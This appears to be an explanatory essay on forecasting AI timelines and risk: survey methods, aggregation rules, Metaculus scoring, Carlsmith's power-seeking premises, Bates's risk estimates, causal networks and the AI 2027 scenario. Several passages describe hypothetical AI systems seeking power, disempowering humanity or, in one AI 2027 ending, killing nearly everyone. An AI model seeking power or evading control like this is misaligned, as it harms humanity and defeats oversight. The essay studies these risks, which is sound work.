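Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents still find only the easy improvements. If they are right, AI's contribution could fall once these run out.

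Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem when AI helps with only part of the work. If training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, training needs 50.5% of the original computing power. That makes it just under twice as efficient, and further gains in the same process reduce the total very little. Progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI can improve the other process too. The acceleration might also be confined to work that computers can check, such as optimising code, with much less effect on the wider economy.

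These limits don't necessarily prevent an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that the software loop can combine with economic loops, which run through revenue and investment. The loops' strengths add up in their equations, so a software loop of 0.6 would pass the threshold if economic loops contributed another 0.5. The economic loops are slower because companies have to raise money and build data centres, and nobody has measured all the quantities needed to estimate them.

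*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, GovAI, October 2026) examines what happens when the number of chips is fixed. Tadepalli objects to models that reduce AI progress to a single number, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power.

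Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. If AI can do 50 kinds of task, each kind gets 20 researchers. If AI becomes able to do 100 kinds, each gets only 10. Greater capability frees the people who were doing the newly automated tasks, but it doesn't increase the number of AI researchers. Greater efficiency does, because the same chips can then run more of them. Tadepalli concludes that capability gains alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power.

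Kwa's model avoids this problem by assuming that AI labour is never scarce. That assumption is hardest to defend in his fastest simulations, where the computing power available per human or AI coder falls far below today's level. Tadepalli's distinction also affects which data forecasters need. A longer time horizon shows that AI can do more kinds of research, but to judge whether the loop would sustain itself, forecasters also need to know how quickly the computing power required for each task is falling.

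## Expert judgement and how forecasts are combined

Many of the numbers in these models are guesses by the people who built them. Forecasters can also work without a model by asking many informed people for probabilities and combining the answers into one distribution. The wording of the questions and the rule for combining the answers can each move the result by decades.

### The AI Impacts surveys

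AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Participants received $50.

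AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 19,874 invitations produced 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
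|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The newest answers are older than they look. Respondents gave them before METR began publishing time horizons.

Because 85% or 90% of the researchers contacted didn't reply, those who did may not be representative. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. It also compared response rates between groups and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. They expected machines to match people sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies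 publish less than they used to. These researchers also tend to expect earlier dates. None of these checks can establish what the non-respondents believe.

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, proposed inviting 4,000 people at random and paying each respondent $100. That would probably raise the response rate, which matters more here than the number of replies. It would cost less than the 2023 survey only if fewer than about 35% of those invited took part.

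### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly divided its respondents into two groups. One group gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, which for the automation of all tasks were 10, 20 and 40 years. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for that milestone reached 50% after 17 years in the group that gave years and after 34 years in the group that gave probabilities.

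*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the way a question is asked affects the raw answers, before any curves are fitted to them. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs, and the second median should have been close to 50%.

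Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. The gap between the two forecasts was 69 years in 2023 and still 56 years in 2024. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem more remote.

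A third approach was to ask researchers how much progress their own area had made towards human level since they entered it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years to reach human level, while direct questions gave medians of 24 years for all tasks and 93 years for all occupations.

The answers about speed are hard to reconcile too. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In the survey's version of that argument, AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Yet the median chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of machines mastering all tasks was only 20%, and the median chance of AI vastly better than people at every profession by then was 10%. These answers don't strictly contradict one another, because the periods differ,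 but respondents seem to find the argument more believable than the event it predicts.

Framing effects are less of a problem for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged. In 2023, even the group that gave later dates expected all tasks to be automated sooner than the two groups combined had in 2022. The evidence for a shift towards earlier dates is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

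Works that cite the 2023 survey rarely report both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 of them and found seven that reported at least one. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points on a curve, so Grace and colleagues filled in the rest using the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Two adjustable numbers set the curve's shape and scale. For example, the median answers for all tasks were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% for those same periods.

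Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But most of the original fits were acceptable, and the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched all three points.

The next step matters far more. Grace and colleagues took the average of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median instead, and also combined the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight:

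| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His version of the occupations curve reaches 50% six years before the published one. The median gives a narrower forecast because it ignores how extreme the minority is. A few people who are confident of early arrival raise the average at early dates, and a few who expect no arrival at all lower the average at late dates.

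Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice here. He is much more confident that a chart should show how far people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances of automation ranging from 1% to 60%. For all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and 100%, so a combined figure in between describes almost nobody's opinion.

### Tournaments and expert panels

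A survey takes 15 minutes, and most respondents have no special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get better forecasts by asking participants for more thought and by including "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. Both superforecasters and experts took part in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

Superforecasters and AI experts remained far apart after months of debate in a forecasting tournament. According to Grace and colleagues, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The groups were small, with 88 superforecasters and 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and the 95% interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%. If the two sides had disagreed only because one hadn't heard the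 other's arguments, the tournament should have narrowed the gap considerably. They probably start from different beliefs about how often predicted catastrophes happen, or about how much weight a novel argument deserves.

The Institute now also runs a standing panel. Every month it surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, with the general public for comparison (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Many questions concern events only a few years away, so the Institute can check the answers. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

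Experts on the panel disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

### Metaculus and distant questions

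Metaculus, a public forecasting site, lets anyone enter a probability or a full probability distribution, combines the entries, and scores each forecaster when the answer is known. In 2023, its median forecast for the arrival of general AI was 2039. In 2025, it was 2031.

Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to state what they believe. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, if she says so, and 0.25 if she says 10%. If each hundredth of a point costs a dollar, she expects to lose $4 less by stating her actual belief.

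The incentive is weaker for questions that close further in the future. If a question closes in 2060 and money earns 5% a year, those $4 are worth about 76 cents today, which won't pay for much research. For a question about extinction, the incentive disappears. If the event happens, nobody will be left to be penalised, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should answer 0% whatever she believes.

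A forecasting question must also have an answer that someone can look up, so question writers replace vague events with checkable ones. Metaculus, for example, defined parity with humans by graduate exams, so the forecasts are about exam results. The expert panel has instead tried asking respondents to predict what its own members will conclude later. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each as the closest match. On average, respondents predicted that 23% would choose the "rapid" scenario.

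The Institute originally reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum announcement of the panel. The share of the panel expected to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, answers 23% but sees no chance of a majority calling it rapid. Someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel agrees, and otherwise expects no one to call it rapid, also answers 23%.

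### Rules for combining probabilities

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. The simplest way to combine the forecasts is to average them, which gives 30%. Another way is to convert the probabilities to odds and take their geometric mean. The odds are 1/9 and 1, and the square root of their product is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%.

Averaging is the natural rule when one of two forecasts is right and nobody knows which. If the forecasts are 10% and 50%, and each is equally likely to be right, the combined probability is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%, or 30%. Averaging also protects against overconfidence, because a forecast of 0.1% lowers the average only slightly more than a forecast of 1%.

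Averaging probabilities limits the influence of a forecaster who gives an extremely low one, which is a defect if that forecaster has information the others lack. As Adamczewski shows, the average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%, although one of the two forecasters now considers the event a tenth as likely. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, from 3.2% to 1.0%.

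The geometric mean of the odds also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both forecasters learn something that triples the odds. The 10% forecast rises to 25%, the 50% forecast rises to 75%, and the combined forecast becomes 50%. Tripling the odds of the earlier combined forecast of 25% also gives 50%, so it doesn't matter whether the forecasts are combined before or after the news. Averaging the probabilities gives 50% if they are combined afterwards, but 56% if they are combined beforehand.

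With a geometric mean, a single 0% forces the result to 0%, however many people disagree. Many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use it without capping the extreme answers. He found that, for these data, the ordinary average behaves roughly like a geometric mean that treats every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. That cap is severe because the survey asked half its respondents about exactly those two probabilities.

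Dates are harder to average than probabilities. When respondents estimated the number of years until there was a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks, the median was 20 and the mean was 1,310, because a few people gave very large numbers. Such answers have little effect on the median, which also gives the same curve whether one combines years or probabilities.

The rule for combining forecasts can matter as much as the choice of experts. In the 2022 tournament, the arithmetic mean of the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians would be 1.7%, and the geometric mean 1.1%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a larger gap in the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers' answers about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The paper also reports language models' answers to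 the question, which varied only a fifth as much and averaged about 10%. That agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text, just as many forecasters who have read the same argument provide less information than their number suggests.

### Mixing models

A forecaster who has several models and doesn't know which is right can also average their probabilities for each year. The combined distribution is usually wider than the individual forecasts, because it includes the disagreement between the models as well as the uncertainty within each one.

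In an invented example, a forecaster trusts two models equally. One extends benchmark trends and gives a bell curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of 3 years. The other is an economic model and gives a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Economic model | 2037 | 2050 | 2063 |
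| Average of the probabilities | 2029 | 2036 | 2058 |
| Average of the dates | 2033 | 2041 | 2049 |

The trend model's 80% interval is about 8 years wide, and the economic model's is 26. Averaging their probabilities gives an interval of 29 years. The variance of the combined distribution is the average of the models' variances plus the variance between their centres, here 54.5 + 81. Averaging the dates instead treats the truth as a compromise between the models and gives an interval of only 17 years. It puts the chance of AI by 2036 at about 22%, compared with 50% from averaging the probabilities.

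Real models disagree much more. Among those that Grace and colleagues list, the median is 2052 for Cotra's biological anchors, 2064 for a model of brain emulation, after 2100 for Davidson's semi-informative priors, and after 3000 for a model based on research insights. Giving them all equal weight would be hard to defend, so someone has to judge how much to trust each. A mixture also accounts only for mistakes on which its models differ, so if they all leave out a war over Taiwan, the mixture does too.

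### Adjusting a model by hand

In December 2025, Lifland adjusted his model's forecast for the Automated Coder to allow for errors that no model on the list covers. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, which lengthened the wait to the median by about 30% and the wait to the 90th percentile by about 60%. His final 80% interval ran from a year and a half to nearly sixty years ahead.

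Lifland's main reason for forecasting a later date than the model was that models contain mistakes their authors haven't found. The group's previous model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland had distrusted it and said 2030, which he later thought looked closer to the truth. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. The model also assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, and he guessed that a data shortage would slow progress a little.

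The argument from experience is weaker than it sounds because the milestone had not yet arrived, and Lifland concluded that his earlier adjustment was right by comparing it with a newer model. Unknown mistakes can also lie in either direction, so they are a better reason to widen a distribution than to shift its centre. By November 2026, Lifland expected AI to be able to do all AI research in 2027, which would mean that coding automation comes well before the later date he had adjusted to.

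Kokotajlo handled the same model differently. He didn't know whether to move its dates earlier or later. He felt that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and he had learned to trust such intuitions because he had relied on them almost entirely to write a well-regarded 2021 forecast of the years to 2026. But he thought this intuition was probably wrong, so he mostly followed the model and moved his own dates later.

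Forecasters guess many of a model's inputs by intuition and can change its output whenever it feels wrong, so it is reasonable to suspect that the model adds nothing to the forecast. The AI Futures Project agrees that nobody should fully trust any model, but thinks it is very hard to weigh so many considerations without one. It thinks a model helps people identify which arguments deserve attention, and lets readers replace a guess they dislike and see how the date changes. It also guesses that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

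Modelling changed the modellers' own forecasts, which is the best evidence that it does more than restate their existing opinions. Improvements to the model between April and December 2025 made their median date for full coding automation three to five years later, a larger shift than all the new data from AI systems caused over the same months. A shift that large is also a reason for caution about the dates, because the next correction to the equations could move them again. Lifland publishes the model's result next to his own forecast, so readers can eventually score the two separately and see whether his adjustments helped.

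## From arrival dates to good and bad outcomes

A forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive doesn't cover how it will affect the world. To estimate the probability of a good or bad outcome, forecasters usually split the outcome into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these chances.

### Nielsen's three steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity*, split Vinge's argument into three claims:

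- A: within 100 years, people will build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers will rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence.
- C: this will transform the world so thoroughly that the human era ends.

C requires B, and B requires A, so

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

where p(B|A) is the probability of B if A has happened. Nielsen didn't argue for particular values. He asked which values a reasonable person could hold when nobody understands intelligence well, and he ruled out the extremes because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were 100% sure they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

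| Position | A | B given A | C given B | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sceptic | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Moderate sceptic | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Moderate enthusiast | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Extreme enthusiast | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Nielsen concluded that defending even the 0.2% takes considerable effort, so a thoughtful person should treat the Singularity as a serious possibility. One reader asked what would stop anyone from giving a moderate probability to any claim about which little is known, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen replied that evidence sometimes justifies a much lower one. A teapot orbiting Saturn would have had to travel on one of the few spacecraft sent there, whose weight engineers control very closely. Nobody has comparable evidence about machine intelligence, so his range mostly reflects ignorance.

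His formula also leaves out other routes to the same result. Another reader pointed out that even without B, software as intelligent as a person could transform the economy because people could copy it and run it fast. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B given A 50%, and C given B 55%, for a product of 14%. If AI that never improves itself has a 30% chance of transforming the world, that route adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, and the total rises to 21%.

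### Carlsmith's six premises

Nielsen's figure covers any transformation, good or bad. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in 2021 and published in 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of one bad outcome. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. He assigned a probability to each premise in his argument, assuming the earlier premises were true.

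| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
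| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

More than a third of the remaining 95% comes from the possibility that nobody can build such systems by 2070, so the 95% is not the probability of a good outcome. Someone who now expects these systems well before 2070 would replace the table's 65% with nearly 100%, which would raise the total to about 8% even if every other number stayed the same.

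Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%, apparently without publishing which premises had changed. Small changes would be enough to produce that increase, because raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, doubles the result.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating tends to produce probabilities that are too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

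Silver should have estimated the chance of clearing the sixth hurdle for a candidate who had already cleared five. Such a candidate would be much stronger than Silver believed when he wrote, but it is hard to estimate as if you had already been surprised five times. People are also reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 100%. Someone who never goes above 80% for a step can't give a ten-step argument more than 11%, however good the argument is. Some of the listed steps may also be unnecessary, like B in Nielsen's formula.

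The number of steps can therefore affect the answer even though it shouldn't. One of Nielsen's readers showed this by splitting the move from B to C in two. If each half gets 20% to 90%, as the whole did, the range for the move becomes 4% to 81%, and the extreme sceptic's total falls from 0.2% to 0.04%. Nielsen answered that the equation is an identity, so splitting a step changes nothing. That is true of the equation, but people still change the total when they give each half the range they would have given the whole.

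A forecaster can also make the opposite error by listing many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimating each and adding them up, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 18%. If the forecaster rates each at 5%, it becomes 40%. According to the post, people rarely do this calculation explicitly and usually just say that there are many routes, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

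### Steps that move together

Suppose two steps each have either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, and a forecaster thinks the two values are equally likely. She would give each step a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But if one unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, sets both values, the chance of both steps is either 1% or 81%, which averages to 41%.

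She can still multiply if she uses the probability of the second step given that the first has happened. Once the first step has happened, the high value is nine times as likely as the low one, so the chance of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The chance of both steps is half of that, or 41%. With six such steps, the chance that all of them happen is 1.6% if they are independent and 27% if they all depend on the same high or low value.

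Carlsmith's third and fifth premises may be linked in this way, since sudden jumps in AI ability would make systems harder to align and harder to stop. Links can also lower the result. For example, a trillion dollars of damage would alert governments and make a complete takeover less likely.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI once someone builds AGI, and said that a figure below 3%, for example, would change its direction. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

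Bates, who posted the essay online as Froolow, adapted Carlsmith's premises and surveyed 42 readers of three online forums, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. The table gives their average answers, calculated as geometric means of the odds.

| Step, given the steps above | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97% | 95% |
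| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that look attractive | 73% | 76% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 63% | 69% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85% | 86% |
| It goes on to disempower humanity permanently | 57% | 76% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87% | 91% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
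| Answer when asked for the overall risk directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The products are about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct answers, which is the direction Yudkowsky's criticism predicts.

Bates then applied a method that Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how common alien civilisations are. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random. It multiplies the six answers and repeats the process 5,000 times. Each result is the level of risk in one possible world. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

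Low risks are so common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of them is 10% instead, the result is below 1%, and raising another to 100% brings it to only 1.3%. Bates summarised the 5,000 results with the geometric mean of their odds, which gave the headline figure of 1.6%.

Commenters objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong summary for someone deciding whether to bet. Suppose the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. In 200 such bets, split evenly between the two cases, the bettor would win about 50, so the right probability is 25% and the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean gives 9%, which would imply an average loss of $11.

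The objection is correct. The most dangerous 5% of the simulated worlds, where the risk is at least 50%, contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average risk, which is more than the headline figure. The ordinary average over all the simulations was about 9.7%. Because the simulation draws each answer independently, multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to the six questions gives the same figure. Almost every respondent also put the overall risk above 1.6%.

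Drawing the answers for each step independently is also a weakness. A respondent who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the others, but the method mixes their answers with everyone else's. Multiplying each person's own six answers and summarising the results in Bates's way gives about 2.3%, compared with 1.6% under independent drawing. Extreme answers have a larger effect, and leaving them out raises the 1.6% to roughly 7%.

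The survey answers also don't show which possible worlds respondents have in mind. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on luck will answer 50%, and so will someone who is sure that alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible but doesn't know which. Only the second person believes that some of the possible worlds are low-risk and others high-risk.

Bates cared more about the distribution than about the headline figure, and wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That advice is sound if research could settle the question. His breakdown also shows that the experts and the full group differed most over whether anyone could contain a misaligned AI that had gained some power. Replacing the group's 57% with the experts' 76% at this step raises the group's product from 18.7% to 24.9%, more than halfway to the experts' figure.

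### Causal networks

Unlike a chain of premises, a Bayesian network can include several routes to the outcome and causes that affect more than one step. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities. The Uncertain Future used a continuous-time version.

In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, a powerful AI has an 80% chance of being misaligned, and people have a 60% chance of failing to contain a misaligned one. If it is easy, both chances are 10%. The network gives a 24.5% chance of an uncontained misaligned AI, whereas multiplying the two average chances would give 16%. Researchers can also update the network with new evidence. If they discover that the AI is misaligned, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of failing to contain it rises from 35% to 54%. The network can also be used to estimate the effect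 of a policy. Better containment that failed only 10% of the time, whether alignment is hard or easy, would cut the risk of an uncontained misaligned AI from 24.5% to 4.5%.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum described an early model of this sort in their 2017 paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. They used fault trees, which engineers draw to trace a failure back through the combinations of events that could cause it, and added points at which people could intervene. They based the model's structure on published arguments about self-improving AI and offered it as a foundation for later calculation.

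The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) was more ambitious. Its seven-person team mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about AI risk and built a software version that could accept probabilities. In 2022 Bates expected it to supply much better numbers than his own. According to *AMTAIR*, a funding proposal for an automated successor, MTAIR showed that formal modelling of these risks is feasible, but people had to read every paper and extract every causal claim by hand. Updating the model also took much manual work, the software put off people without special training, and the model blended different worldviews instead of letting users compare them. These faults are plausible, though they also help the proposal's case for funding.

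*AMTAIR* is a proposal for about $200,000 over a year to have language models extract the networks from published work and link them to live forecasts on sites such as Metaculus. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.7 identified the variables and causal links in Carlsmith's work as accurately as human annotators, according to the proposal. Other texts are harder because they contain sentences such as "As AI systems become more capable, governance challenges will increase", which doesn't show whether capability causes the challenges directly or through something else.

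Automation would solve only part of the problem, because a perfect extraction of Carlsmith's argument would still contain his guesses. The number of guesses also grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024 unless the modeller simplifies. AI as Normal Technology argues that no past event is a guide to losing control of a superintelligent machine, so few of these probabilities can come from data.

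McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a less demanding approach in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk. They then estimated how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Suppose a forecaster puts that risk at 10% and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If she would raise her forecast to 30% if the sign appeared, she must lower it to 5% if it didn't, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. By 2030, others can check whether the sign appeared and whether she revised her forecast as she had said she would, but they still can't check whether her original 10% was accurate.

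### One detailed story beside a distribution

A scenario such as *AI 2027* follows a single path through such a network. Eli Lifland and his co-authors had probability distributions for the main dates but also wrote one specific story. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that many people had said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through how it would happen. A concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute, and more people will finish it than will finish an abstract argument.

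The story also includes events that someone working only from Carlsmith's six premises might never think of. China steals the leading company's model, which intensifies the race. An employee leaks evidence of misalignment to a newspaper, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. Each of these events could be a variable in a causal network.

The authors had to decide what would make the story realistic. Choosing the most likely event at every point produces a future with too few surprises. If some startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, a story built from the most likely months will never include one, but the chance of at least one in three years is 67%. Lifland thinks they should perhaps have included more such events. They tried to make the broad course of events the most likely one and accepted that many details were improbable. For example,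 he recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the AI's particular goals in the story.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the race continues and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and aligns its AI. The team wrote two because they feared that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They wanted the good ending to hold up even if alignment took more than a few months, but couldn't write a version whose politics they believed. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, so it would be a mistake to read the first ending as his forecast.

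Many readers took the story's date for the forecast. Lifland said on AXRP that the group hadn't expected so much attention to the timeline, and that some people were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the group's median. The vividness that attracts readers also makes a story seem more probable than it is, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. A story is also harder to revise than a curve. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and had moved later by publication, but the date stayed because shifting the plot by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting.

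Publishing the distribution alongside the story doesn't fully prevent such mistakes. Journalists attributed Lifland's curves on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although Lifland's name was beside the graphs. The authors had also hoped that critics would respond with their own scenarios, which would have shown readers a range of futures, but few good ones appeared. In the group's next scenario, which Lifland described before its release, the American government acts as the authors hope it will. That makes the scenario partly a recommendation, so reading it as a forecast would be a bigger mistake.

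## How the forecasts have been tested

Nobody can score a forecast of the Singularity until it arrives or the forecast's dates have passed. Until then, forecasters have four partial tests. They can score predictions of nearer events, run a model on old data to see whether it would have forecast what followed (back-testing), vary a model's inputs (sensitivity analysis), and check how their published dates change over time.

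### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule converts a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. The Brier score averages the penalty from the Metaculus example, the squared difference between each probability p and its outcome o (1 or 0):

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

The logarithmic score uses only q, the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

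log score = −ln q

Like the Brier score, the log score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did. His Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36, and his log score is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Other answers would have scored as follows:

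| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% (McLau) | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The log score is much harsher on people who call something nearly certain and turn out to be wrong.

One bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. Even if only four of ten such forecasts came true, that wouldn't be strong evidence of poor calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 17% of the time.

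Scores can also compare forecasts of transformative AI itself, but they do little to show which forecaster is right while it hasn't arrived. The two invented forecasters gave it a 2% and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it arrives by then, someone who had trusted them equally should trust the second ten times as much as the first. If it doesn't, that person should trust the first only about 1.2 times as much as the second (0.98/0.8).

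### Predictions since 1950

The best-known test of older forecasts uses 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected for the Singularity Institute. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a person gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to use judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong mentions that the list included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

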